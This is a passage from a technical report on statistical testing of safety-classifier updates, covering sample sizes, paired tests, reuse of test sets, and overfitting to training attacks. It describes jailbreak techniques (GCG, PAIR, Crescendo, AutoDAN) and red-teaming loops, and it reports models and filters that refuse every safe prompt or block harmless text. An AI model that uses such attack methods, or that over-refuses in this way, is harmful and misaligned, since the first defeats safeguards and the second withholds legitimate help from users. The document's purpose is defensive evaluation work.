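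By the same rule, a developer could show that a rate is below 0.1% with 3,000 prompts and no false positives. But a good candidate would usually fail this test. If its true rate were 0.05%, half the budget, the developer would expect 1.5 false positives, and the chance of seeing none would be $e^{-1.5}$, or 22%. A larger test can allow a few errors and still rule out a rate of 0.1%:

| Harmless prompts | False positives allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.05% |
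|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 5% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 3% | 44% |
| 20,000 | 12 | 4% | 79% |
| 30,000 | 20 | 4% | 92% |

These figures come from the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count of rare events, given the expected count. With 10,000 prompts and a true rate of 0.1%, the expected count is 10. The chance of four or fewer is 2.9% and the chance of five or fewer is 6.7%, so four is the most the test can allow. A developer with a budget of 0.1% therefore has to set the threshold for a rate well below 0.1%, or the candidate will probably fail.

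To show with 95% confidence that a classifier meets a minimum recall of 95% on biological weapons, a developer needs it to catch 59 test attacks without a miss. A classifier with exactly 95% recall would do that just under 5% of the time ($0.95^{59}$). One with a true recall of 98% would pass this test only about 30% of the time.

### Telling two small rates apart

Comparing two versions takes more cases than checking one against a fixed budget, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose the incumbent's false-positive rate is 0.1% and the candidate's is 0.15%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the two are equal. If each version runs on its own independent sample, the number of prompts per version is

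$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{6.185 \times 0.002497}{0.0005^2} \approx 62{,}000$$

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. With 62,000 prompts per version, the developer would expect 62 false positives from the incumbent and 93 from the candidate. Detecting a doubling to 0.2% takes about 18,500 prompts per version, while a rise to 0.125% takes about 222,000. Testing the candidate alone against a fixed limit of 0.1% would take about 29,000 prompts to detect a true rate of 0.15%.

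*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does this calculation, and can also simulate the case where both versions find the same items difficult.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a developer runs each version on 2,000 harmless prompts. The old version blocks two and the new version blocks six. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 29% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant, even though the measured rate has tripled. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.08 percentage points to a rise of 0.48. At the upper end, the new version would wrongly block 48,000 more of every ten million harmless requests.

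If the rule is to accept any candidate without a statistically significant regression, a candidate passes more easily on a small test. With 50 prompts, almost no regression is significant, so almost every candidate passes.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the candidate is worse by at least the tolerance in the promotion rule, which statisticians call the margin. The candidate passes only if the data rule this out, meaning that the upper confidence limit for the increase in false positives is below the margin. Feng and colleagues set up their approval tests for medical software this way. With a margin of 0.05 percentage points, the candidate with six false positives clearly fails. If both versions had a true false positive rate of 0.1%, the developer would need to test each on about 49,000 prompts to give the candidate an 80% chance of passing.

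*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such bounds in advance and, as a further check, compares two samples from the same model, where any difference has to be noise. A developer can test a promotion rule in the same way, by repeatedly splitting the test set into random halves and comparing the incumbent's results on them. If the rule finds a "significant" change much more than 5% of the time, its error estimates are too small.

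### Counting changed verdicts

On the attack side, the developer should run both versions on the same attacks and count the verdicts that changed. For example, with 1,000 attacks:

| | Candidate catches | Candidate misses |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent catches | 835 | 25 |
| Incumbent misses | 40 | 100 |

Recall rises from 86.0% to 87.5%. The 935 attacks with unchanged verdicts give no evidence about which version is better, and McNemar's test ignores them. If the versions were equally good, each of the 65 changed verdicts would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test compares the difference with what 65 coin tosses would produce:

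$$z = \frac{40 - 25}{\sqrt{40 + 25}} = 1.86$$

This corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.06, meaning that equally good versions would differ by at least this much, in either direction, about 6% of the time. (An exact binomial calculation gives 0.08.) The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.1 to +3.1 points. A one-sided test for improvement halves the p-value to 0.03, so the candidate would pass at the 5% level. The developer has to choose the test before seeing the result.

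If the developer had tested the versions on separate sets of 1,000 attacks, the same gain of 1.5 points would have a p-value of 0.32. The standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies from sample to sample, would be 1.5 points instead of 0.8. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this reduction "free" and recommends paired comparisons wherever practical. When both versions' scores vary equally, pairing reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the correlation between them. (Miller's worked example has a correlation of 0.5 and lists the reduction as a third, but his formula gives a half.) Two versions of one classifier usually share most of their errors, so pairing reduces the variance substantially.

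If a share $c$ of verdicts changes and the true net gain is $d$, the number of attacks needed for 80% power in a one-sided 5% test is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{6.185\,c}{d^2}$$

When 6.5% of verdicts change between versions, as in the example, detecting a true gain of three percentage points takes about 450 attacks. A gain of 1.5 points takes about 1,800, and a gain of one point takes about 4,000.

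Pairing also helps with harmless traffic. Suppose that out of every 100,000 harmless prompts, both versions block 80, the incumbent alone blocks another 20, and the candidate alone blocks another 70. The block rates are again 0.1% for the incumbent and 0.15% for the candidate, but only 0.09% of verdicts change, so the developer needs about 22,000 prompts instead of 62,000 per version. An exact test would need somewhat more, because the formula is less accurate when only about 20 verdicts change.

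Renggli and colleagues point out that to measure the difference in accuracy between two versions, reviewers need to label only the cases where the versions' verdicts differ. If at most 10% of verdicts change, about 2,200 labels are enough to measure that difference to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability.

When the measure is attack success, random variation in the protected model adds noise. The developer can reduce it by running each attack several times and averaging the results, though the repeated runs still count as one attack. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is spread evenly, two runs per case cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

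### Ten versions of one attack are not ten attacks

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Variants of one attack are not, because a classifier that catches one will probably catch the others. If a test set has groups of $m$ related cases and the results within a group have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ cases provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

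independent ones. Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. With 1,000 attacks and a correlation of 0.1:

| Arrangement | Equivalent independent attacks | Standard error compared with independent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated attacks | 1,000 | 1.0 times |
| 100 families of 10 | 526 | 1.4 times |
| 40 families of 25 | 294 | 1.8 times |
| 10 families of 100 | 92 | 3.3 times |

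Miller found effects of similar size in real benchmarks. On one that asks several questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was three times the usual estimate. On another, which translates the same mathematics questions into several languages, it was almost twice the usual estimate. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The correct standard errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times the published ones.

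The developer doesn't have to know the correlation. It is enough to resample whole families, a form of bootstrapping:

1. List the attack families in the test set. Suppose there are 20.
2. Draw 20 families at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Include every attack from each family drawn, and calculate the candidate's gain over the incumbent.
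4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The spread of the gains is the uncertainty, and the value that 95% of them exceed is the lower limit for a one-sided test.

Suppose the 1,000 attacks above came from 20 families of 50, and 30 of the 40 newly caught attacks came from the role-play family. On the other 19 families, the candidate catches 10 new attacks and misses 25 that the incumbent caught. About 36% of the resamples contain no role-play attacks, and in those the candidate does worse than the incumbent by an average of 1.6 points. The standard error rises from 0.8 to about 3 points. The candidate is better at catching role-play attacks, but there is no evidence that it is better at catching others.

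With fewer than about 20 families, resampling is unreliable because it can only reshuffle the few techniques the developer found. Adding a new family then helps more than adding variants of an old one. If the same harmful requests appear in every family, the developer should also resample by request and use the wider interval. Harmless traffic has groups too, since one business customer may send thousands of messages from a single template.

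### Choosing the best of ten candidates

Suppose a developer trains ten candidates, none of them better than the incumbent. If each has a 5% chance of passing and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

The winner's score is also too high. The best of ten equally good candidates will on average score about 1.5 standard errors above its true level. With a standard error of 0.8 points, that is an apparent gain of 1.2 points from luck alone.

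One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the permitted error by the number of candidates. Each candidate then has to pass at 0.5%, and the overall chance of a false pass falls to 4.9%. The stricter threshold nearly doubles the number of test cases needed for the same power. Holm's procedure, which is slightly less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 5%/10, the next with 5%/9 and so on, and stops at the first failure. *evalci* applies such corrections to every comparison the developer ran, including any the developer might prefer not to report.

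Candidates from the same training data resemble one another, so their lucky passes tend to occur together. The true figure is therefore below 40%, and the Bonferroni correction is too strict. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, developed corrections that account for this correlation. In their tests, these corrections kept bad approvals under control while allowing substantially more of the beneficial updates through.

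A simpler remedy is to use two test sets. The developer compares all ten candidates on the first, picks one, and tests only that one on a second, unused set. Its chance of a false pass on the second set is 5%, however lucky it was on the first. The developer should report only the second score.

Requiring a candidate to meet several conditions makes it more likely that a good one is rejected. A good candidate with a 90% chance of meeting each of eight independent conditions would meet all eight only 43% of the time, so the developer needs high power on each condition. No correction for multiple tests is necessary, because a bad candidate can't pass by getting lucky on just one condition.

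### How pass-or-fail answers wear out a test set

An untouched test set loses its independence when developers use its results to choose the next candidate. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competition leaderboards that works this way. A contestant submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combined guesses score well above 50% on the hidden cases but only 50% on any others. With 1,000 hidden cases, learning whether each of 200 submissions scored above 50% is enough to reach about 60%.

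An honest developer can do this unintentionally, because keeping each change to the training recipe after a pass and dropping it after a fail also selects for whatever happens to suit those particular test cases.

Renggli and colleagues calculate how large a set has to be to survive this. After $H$ pass-or-fail answers, there are $2^H$ possible histories, and each could lead the developer to a different next candidate. The test set must be large enough to give the right answer for all of them. To measure a rate to within $\epsilon$, with a chance $\delta$ of being wrong, the worst-case requirement is

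$$n = \frac{\ln(\text{number of histories}) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

For 99.99% reliability, this gives:

| Use of the test set | Histories | Cases for ±5 points | Cases for ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 1 | 1,800 | 46,000 |
| 32 candidates, developer never learns the results | 32 | 2,500 | 63,000 |
| 32 candidates, developer learns each result | $2^{32}$ | 6,300 | 157,000 |

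Their system has an option that needs fewer test cases. The developer keeps using the same test set until a version passes, then has to replace it. While the set is in use, every earlier result on it must have been a failure, so the requirement is the same as in the second row. This suits a safety classifier well, because putting a new version into production is a natural time to collect new attacks.

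### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method limits what a developer can learn from a hidden test set by reporting a score only when it is clearly better than the last one. It works as follows:

1. Choose a step size, such as two percentage points. At the start, there is no best score.
2. Measure the new candidate's error rate on the hidden set.
3. If this is lower than the best reported error rate by more than the step, report it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step, and record it as the new best.
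4. Otherwise, report the old best again.

A developer who makes a small change learns nothing from a small, lucky gain. Because the error rate can't fall below zero, a two-point step allows at most about 50 improvements, however many candidates the developer submits. This keeps the number of possible histories low.

With $\eta$ for the step and $n$ for the number of hidden cases, Blum and Hardt prove that after $t$ candidates, the chance that the reported best differs from the true best by more than $\epsilon + \eta$ is at most

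$$\exp\left(-2\epsilon^2 n + (1/\eta + 2)\ln(4t/\eta) + 1\right)$$

The proof holds however the developer chooses each candidate, but it requires the hidden cases to be independent draws from one fixed population. The guarantee also requires many cases. With $\epsilon$ and $\eta$ both at five points, 95% confidence takes about 35,000 cases for 32 candidates. The method is more advantageous when the developer tests many candidates, since 1,000 candidates need only about 50,000 cases.

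For practical use, Blum and Hardt offer a version without a fixed step, which reports a new score if the gain exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. They describe this as a mainly heuristic test at roughly the 15% level. That is too lenient for a promotion rule, but the developer can require a larger gain. In a replay of 1,785 submissions to a real competition, the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original, so the restriction did little harm.

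The guarantee covers one score and one stream of candidates. If several teams use the same set and share what they learn, they need more cases. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that increasing the number of cases in proportion to the number of separate accounts is enough. A promotion rule with conditions on both recall and false positives would also need to restrict what developers learn about each.

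### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a method that can answer many kinds of question about a hidden set. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares the hidden set with data that the developer can already see:

1. Set a tolerance, such as four points, and a budget for the number of times the two sets may disagree.
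2. For each question, such as a candidate's recall, calculate the answer on both sets.
3. If the two answers differ by less than the tolerance plus a little random noise, return the answer from the visible data. The developer learns only that the hidden set roughly agrees.
4. If they differ by more, return the hidden set's answer with noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
5. When the budget runs out, stop answering and collect a new hidden set.

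The noise limits how much any single hidden case can affect what the developer learns. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is close to the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. Like the Ladder's guarantee, the proof assumes that cases are drawn independently from a fixed population.

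The researchers demonstrated the problem and the remedy on data with random labels, so no classifier could be expected to score above 50% on new examples. They used a hidden set of 10,000 examples to check which of 10,000 features seemed to predict the label, built a classifier from 500 of them, and tested it on the same hidden set. Reusing the set inflated the score to over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported score differed from 50% by no more than the tolerance.

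That experiment used much less noise than the proof requires. The theorem's formula requires almost five million hidden cases to answer 32 questions to within five points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one disagreement. No developer has that many attacks, so for a safety classifier the method is useful as a design but doesn't provide a guarantee.

Recall on the training attacks is a poor choice for the visible answer, because it will differ every time from recall on families kept out of training, and these differences will use up the budget. The developer can instead divide the unseen families at random into an open development set and a hidden one, since the proof holds for any source of the visible answer.

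### The reassuring evidence from image recognition

Test sets in machine learning have remained useful after more reuse than this theory might suggest. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

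Later models gained more on the new images than on the old ones, whereas they should have gained less if reuse had caused the drop. Each point of improvement on the old set went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder. They can't rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by the same amount, but that wouldn't change the ranking. Blum and Hardt also found little overfitting in the competition they replayed.

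Recht and colleagues give two possible reasons. Researchers may have acted only on clear improvements, as if they were using the Ladder. Or the models may have been too similar to overfit the test set, since everyone trained them on the same data with similar methods. The second reason doesn't apply to a safety classifier's update cycle, because the training data change in every round, often in direct response to failures. The first applies only if the promotion rule requires a clear gain.

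The ranking was also less stable among models with close scores. Two ImageNet models that ranked first and fourth on the old images, 0.4 points apart, tied at 72.2% on the new ones. Many promotion decisions depend on differences not much larger than 0.4 points.

The greatest difference is that attacks, unlike photographs, change in response to the classifier. A set of last year's attacks therefore becomes less relevant even if nobody has overfitted to it. Both the Ladder and the reusable holdout help keep a developer's estimate accurate for the population that the hidden cases came from, but not for attacks invented since.

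Replacing the test set solves this but makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. Recht and colleagues shifted average ImageNet accuracy by 14 points just by changing how strongly human labellers had to agree on an image, even though every label was correct. The developer therefore has to run both the current classifier and the new version on each new set.

### A test plan for one release

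Suppose a developer has five candidates and wants to release one. The plan, written before training, is to compare all five on a development set, choose one and fix its threshold. That candidate and the incumbent then run once on four sets that nobody has used:

| Test set | Size | Condition for passing | Chance that a good candidate passes | Chance that a bad candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
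| Ordinary harmless traffic | 30,000 | At most 20 false positives | 92% (true rate 0.05%) | 4% (true rate 0.1%) |
| Hard negatives | 1,000 | At most 38 false positives | 94% (true rate 3%) | Under 5% (true rate 5%) |
| Old attacks | 2,500 | Lower limit for the change in recall above −1 point | 80% (no change) | 5% (1 point worse) |
| Families never trained on | 40 families of 25 | Gain of at least 3 points, with a lower limit above zero | 80% (5 points better) | 5% (no better) |

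The attack rows depend on guesses, which the developer should base on earlier rounds. The guesses here are that 2% of verdicts change on old attacks and 12% on new families, that grouping halves the effective number of old attacks, and that the correlation within new families is 0.1. All lower limits are one-sided 95% limits from resampling by family.

Each row looks reasonable alone, but if the results are independent, a candidate that is good in every respect would pass all four only about 55% of the time. With 4,400 old attacks and 70 new families, the chance rises to about 75%. If the developer can't find 70 families, the alternatives are to accept more failures or to promote only candidates with larger gains.

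Suppose the developer runs the larger plan. The chosen candidate has 17 false positives on ordinary traffic and 31 on hard negatives. On new families it gains 4.6 points, with a lower limit of 2.1. On the 4,400 old attacks, it catches 30 that the incumbent missed but misses 60 that the incumbent caught, a net loss of 0.7 points. That loss is within the one-point tolerance, but the lower limit of −1.2 is outside it, so the candidate fails and the incumbent stays.

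Adding old attacks until the lower limit moves above −1 makes a false pass more likely, because each extra check is another chance to pass by luck. Two checks at the 5% level, the second after doubling the sample, raise the chance of a false pass to about 8%. A developer who wants the option of a second batch has to write it into the plan and use a stricter limit at each check, as Feng and colleagues do in their approval tests for medical software.

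## Overfitting to the attacks used in training

A candidate classifier can pass a large, carefully planned test and still fail against later attacks if the test attacks were too similar to the training attacks. This can happen in several ways, and each needs its own test and fix.

### Four faults and their signs

Suppose every attack in a training batch asks for dangerous instructions in the form of a film script.

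| Fault | Sign | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised wording | The classifier blocks the scripts it trained on but lets reworded ones through | Paraphrases of the training attacks |
| One attack family learned | It blocks harmful scripts, however worded, but misses the same requests in code or another language | Families kept out of training |
| Surface form taken for harm | It blocks harmless film scripts | Harmless texts in the attack's form |
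| Attacker model that has stopped varying | The attacker writes nothing but film scripts, and its success falls while that of other attackers does not | Other attackers, run against the same versions |

A classifier that blocks every film script also catches reworded attacks written as scripts. High recall on paraphrases therefore doesn't prove that it recognises harm, and can hide that it has memorised the wording of its training attacks. A classifier that blocks 95% of harmful scripts and 90% of harmless ones has mostly learned to detect scripts.

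When an attacker keeps using the same kind of attack, its success rate falls from round to round because the classifier has learned to detect that attack. A developer can easily mistake this for real progress, because the success rate would also fall if the classifier were getting better at detecting attacks in general.

### Safe after three rounds, but only against familiar attacks

*The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening*, a 2026 conference paper, shows how quickly a training loop can appear to succeed. The loop trains the protected model itself to refuse attacks, without a separate classifier. The attacker and the model trained against each other, and attack success fell to a safe level within three rounds.

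The result did not carry over to other attack families. The paper tested models that were each hardened against one of three attacks. In PAIR, a language model keeps rewriting a request in response to the target's answers. Crescendo starts with innocent questions and works towards the harmful one over several turns. AutoDAN generates new prompts by selecting, combining and mutating the best ones. A model hardened against any one of these still failed against more than 10% of attacks from families outside its training.

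Training on several families together did not solve the problem either. The paper varied the share of harmless data in the training mix and audited the results for safety on direct requests, refusals of harmless requests, and robustness across families. None of the mixes it tried passed all three audits. An auditor who ran only two of them could easily have missed this, because versions that were not robust passed two of the three possible pairs of audits.

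For a separate classifier, the equivalent measures are recall on plain harmful requests, the false-positive rate, and recall on attack families kept out of training. Changing the threshold won't make a classifier recognise a technique it hasn't learned.

### Perfect scores from refusing everything

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) is a training method that keeps a pool of attacks and repeatedly regenerates some of them against the model as it changes. It uses GCG, an attack that adds a string of characters to a request and optimises the string until the model complies. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one seven-billion-parameter model this way and tested it at several points during training.

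They used one fixed set of GCG attacks throughout. At three points, they also used GCG and AutoDAN to generate new attacks against the then-current model. To test harmless use, they measured refusals on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, and had people rate the answers to 60 harmless prompts.

| Training step | Fixed GCG attacks that succeed | New GCG attacks that succeed | New AutoDAN attacks that succeed | Safe prompts refused | Clearly helpful answers |
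|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 15% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 27.0% | 22.8% | 25% |

At step 50, the model stopped every attack, but it also refused every safe prompt in XSTest, and the raters found none of its 60 answers even partly helpful. At step 100, it still stopped all the fixed attacks and refused all the safe prompts. Any promotion rule with a limit on wrongful blocking would have rejected both versions, while a rule based on attack success alone would have ranked them first.

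The model later became more useful and less safe at the same time. At step 250, the fixed attacks succeeded 3.5% of the time, while new attacks made with the same technique succeeded 41.5% of the time. Overfitting may not explain the whole gap, because GCG tailors its strings to one model, so attacks made for one version tend to work less well against another. Still, fixed attack sets generally make a defence look stronger than it is, and a developer who relied on this one would have underestimated what an attacker could do.

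The new GCG attacks also succeeded more often than the AutoDAN attacks, although the model had trained on GCG and not on AutoDAN. So this model's main weakness at step 250 was that it had not learned to resist new GCG attacks, despite training on that technique.

Lan and colleagues also altered a few directions in the model's internal activations to see what controlled its refusals. At step 500, this returned the fixed attacks' success rate to zero but raised refusals of safe prompts from 22.8% to 96.8%. In this model, resistance to attacks and refusal of harmless prompts seem to depend on much the same internal features. The evidence comes from one model and one training run, with two kinds of new attack. At step 500, 58% of the fixed attacks succeeded against an otherwise similar model with ordinary training, so R2D2 helped against those attacks. Lan and colleagues did not test the comparison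 model against new attacks.

### RvB and the 96% baseline

Two other studies report that updating a defence in a loop made it generalise beyond the attacks used in training. Both update a separate filter, so they are closer to this report's subject than R2D2 is.

*RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets an automated attacker against a guardrail made of written rules. GPT-4o-mini applies the rules to each prompt. After each round, it studies the attacks that got through and adds rules, so no weights need training. The attacker can make up to 30 attempts at each harmful request.

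Over four rounds, the attacker's failure rate rose from 0% to 45% of requests. When it succeeded, it needed an average of 11 attempts, up from 1.5. This is good evidence of progress, because the attacker wrote new attacks against the latest guardrail in every round. However, it still succeeded on more than half of the requests. Every round also used the same attacker, so the guardrail may have adapted to its style of attack.

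Later versions also did better on attacks from earlier rounds. This shows that new rules did not undo old ones, but not that the guardrail blocks new attacks, because the earlier attacks had helped shape the rules.

To check for overfitting, Huang and colleagues tested the first and last versions on prompts from four outside benchmarks. On JailbreakBench, the first version blocked 96 of 100 prompts and the last blocked 99. Even if the last version blocked everything the first one did, this is weak evidence of improvement, because if two equally good versions disagreed on three prompts, all three would favor the same version one time in four. The first version's score was also so high that the test could not have shown a gain of more than four points.

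The 96% also shows that these prompts were easy, since the first guardrail stopped nearly all of them but none of the attacker's requests. A better test would give a different attacker, such as PAIR, the same 30 attempts against both versions. Huang and colleagues could have afforded this test, as they report that their most expensive round cost $4.31.

The guardrail's near-zero false-positive rate has a similar weakness, and harmless prompts from real users would have been a harder test. The harmless prompts used to measure the rate came from a language model, three for each harmful prompt, and the system used prompts from the same source to check its rules before adopting them.

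### What SISF's filter learned

*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) describes SISF, a system with two layers. A fast filter checks each request against stored rules. If the request passes, GPT-4o judges the model's answer before the user receives it. Whenever the judge blocks an answer, another language model writes a new rule for the filter.

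Slater let the system learn from the first 260 prompts of AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, then froze its rules and tested it on the other 260. One prompt got through in each half, so attack success was 0.38% both times. But nearly all of this stability comes from the judge:

| Outcome for the 260 unseen prompts | Number |
|---|---|
| Blocked by the learned rules | 178 (68.5%) |
| Missed by the rules, caught by the judge | 81 |
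| Missed by both | 1 |

The judge did not learn during the experiment, so only the 68.5% figure measures the loop's effect. Slater likewise calls this figure the true measure of generalisation.

The unseen prompts also closely resembled the training prompts. Both sets came from AdvBench, which consists of undisguised requests for harmful material. This is the split within one source described earlier, and neither set used an attack technique. Slater acknowledges that the test doesn't cover attacks from other sources, disguised requests or long conversations.

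A further experiment shows two of the four faults at work. SISF writes two kinds of rule. One blocks any text whose meaning is very close to that of a known attack, and the other blocks texts that contain certain combinations of words. Slater ran the system with each kind alone:

| Rules allowed | Rules written | Harmful prompts the rules blocked (of 520) | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
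| Similar meaning | 161 | 36 | 0% |
| Word patterns | 142 | 279 | 5% |

The similarity rules come close to memorising, since each blocks little more than the attack that prompted it. They catch almost nothing new, though they also harm nobody. The word patterns catch more, but partly because they treat a phrase as a sign of harm. One rule, written after a request about identity theft, included the phrase "avoid detection", and Slater notes that it would have caught a request about suicide that used the same words. It might also block a wildlife photographer asking how to avoid detection by deer.

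In both studies, "unseen" mainly means new requests. ReSI's test with X-Teaming was more demanding because that attack technique was not used in training. Success on new requests does not necessarily extend to new ways of disguising them. Sangfor's guardrail, for example, gained little on most threats before it was trained on them.

### The Evaluation Game

*The Evaluation Game* (Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) models mathematically when such patches also protect against new attacks. In each round, an evaluator sends attacks to an AI model. Between rounds, a trainer fine-tunes the model on those attacks and variations of them. In the theory, training on a text protects the model against all texts within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it, but no others.

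If $E_n$ is the evaluator's batch in round $n$, and $V_\varepsilon(D_n)$ is the area that the training set $D_n$ protects at the start of that round, the share of attacks that succeed is

$$r_n = \frac{|E_n \setminus V_\varepsilon(D_n)|}{|E_n|}$$

The evaluator wins by keeping this share above an agreed level for an agreed number of rounds.

In the simplest example, the attacks lie on a circle with a circumference of 1. The evaluator has five attacks, at 0, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5, and sends one per round. The trainer can make variations of a known attack by moving it a third of the way round the circle. Moving the attack at 0 this way gives a variation at 1/3, which is 1/15 away from the evaluator's attack at 2/5.

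If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/15, this variation protects against nothing the evaluator will send. The trainer has to wait for each attack to succeed once, and the evaluator wins five rounds. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.08, slightly above 1/15, the game can go like this:

| Round | Evaluator's attack | Result | What the trainer adds | Attacks now covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Succeeds | 0 | 0 |
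| 2 | 1/5 | Succeeds | 1/5, and both known attacks moved by 1/3 | 0, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 |
| 3 | 4/5 | Succeeds | 4/5 | All five |
| 4 | Any | Fails | | |

(Wang and colleagues also count three successes, but they have the evaluator send its attacks in order. The third would then be the one at 2/5, which by their own definition the trainer has already covered.)

With $p$ attacks and a trainer who moves in steps of $1/q$, the threshold is

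$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{\gcd(p,q)}{pq}$$

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. Wang and colleagues call the change at this point a phase transition, because a tiny increase in $\varepsilon$ turns useless variations into useful ones. How well the two players' moves fit together matters too. If the evaluator has six attacks instead of five, moving one by a third lands exactly on another. A trainer who uses every variation then needs to see only two attacks to cover all six, even if $\varepsilon$ is close to zero.

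The kind of variation in the training attacks therefore matters more than the number of variants. Training a classifier on a thousand polite rephrasings of an attack may not help it catch the same attack translated into code.

The theory depends on the strong assumptions that the trainer sees every attack the evaluator sends, that both players can only transform attacks they already have, and that protection reaches equally far around every text. Real attackers also invent new attacks, so a trainer who had covered the whole circle could still lose to one that isn't on it.

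Wang and colleagues tested the assumption that protection is local. They fine-tuned three protected models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on 47 jailbreak prompts and tested them on 2,999 others. All three models refused less often when prompts were further from the training prompts. They refused at most one in 30 harmless requests, so they had not simply learned to refuse everything. But the refusal rate declined gradually, without the sharp edge assumed in the theory. The training was very light and used only 47 prompts, so protection from larger updates may spread further.

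Outside testers should withhold some of their attacks from the developer. If they hand over every attack they used, the developer can patch exactly those, and a second test with the same attacks can't show whether the classifier has been repaired or has only memorised them.

### When the attacker stops varying

An attacker model that trains alongside the defence can end up using fewer kinds of attack, which is why OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many targets at once. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) investigates the cause. In each iteration, an attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. A judge model marked each attack as a success or failure, and the attacker earned a reward only for successes.

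Tava tracked the attacker's variety with a measure from an earlier paper, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026). If $d_b(u)$ is the average distance in meaning between the attacks on request $b$ after $u$ iterations, then

$$\text{diversity retention} = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

A value of 1 means the attacks are as varied as those of the untrained attacker. After 12 iterations, the value was 0.89 when the target model was also training and 0.50 when it stayed fixed. As the target trains, old attacks stop working, which seems to delay the loss of variety but not prevent it.

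The attacker's reward is the likely cause. Attacks that most resembled a successful attack from the previous iteration succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled a failed one. An attacker rewarded only for success can therefore earn more by writing near-copies of attacks that worked. Tava ran each condition only once and does not claim to have proved the cause.

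The attacker's success rate can be slow to show that its attacks have become too narrow. An attacker that relies mostly on one kind of attack can keep succeeding until the target learns to resist it. The developer should therefore measure the variety of attacks directly in every round.

*CHASE* (2026) shows that a decline across training rounds is hard to interpret on its own. It trained an attacker and a protected model against each other over three iterations. The model's gain per iteration shrank from 23 points to 10, and the average score for how convincing the attacker's results were fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. *CHASE* interprets the shrinking gains as a sign that the contest was settling down, but an attacker that had stopped varying its attacks could produce the same figures.

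### Leave-one-family-out tests

The most direct way to test for overfitting to known techniques is to repeat the held-out-family test described earlier, leaving out each attack family in turn. Each time, the developer trains a version on all the other families, sets its threshold to give the same false-positive rate as the other versions, and measures its recall on the held-out family.

Suppose a developer does this with four families of equal size and gets these recall figures:

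| Family | Incumbent | Retrained without this family | Retrained with all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 60% | 82% | 97% |
| Persuasive framing | 55% | 74% | 95% |
| Rare languages | 40% | 43% | 94% |
| Encoded text | 20% | 18% | 99% |
| Average | 44% | 54% | 96% |

An ordinary test would show recall rising from 44% to 96%. On techniques new to the classifier, the same training method raises recall to only 54%, and most of that gain comes from two attack families that probably have something in common. Training on the other families does not improve recall on encoded text. The developer could try decoding such text before the classifier reads it, since more examples of role-play are unlikely to help.

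The result of leaving an attack family out of training depends on how the developer defines the families. If two similar encodings count as separate families, leaving one out tests little because the classifier still trains on the other. It is safer to merge similar families and to report the worst result as well as the average.

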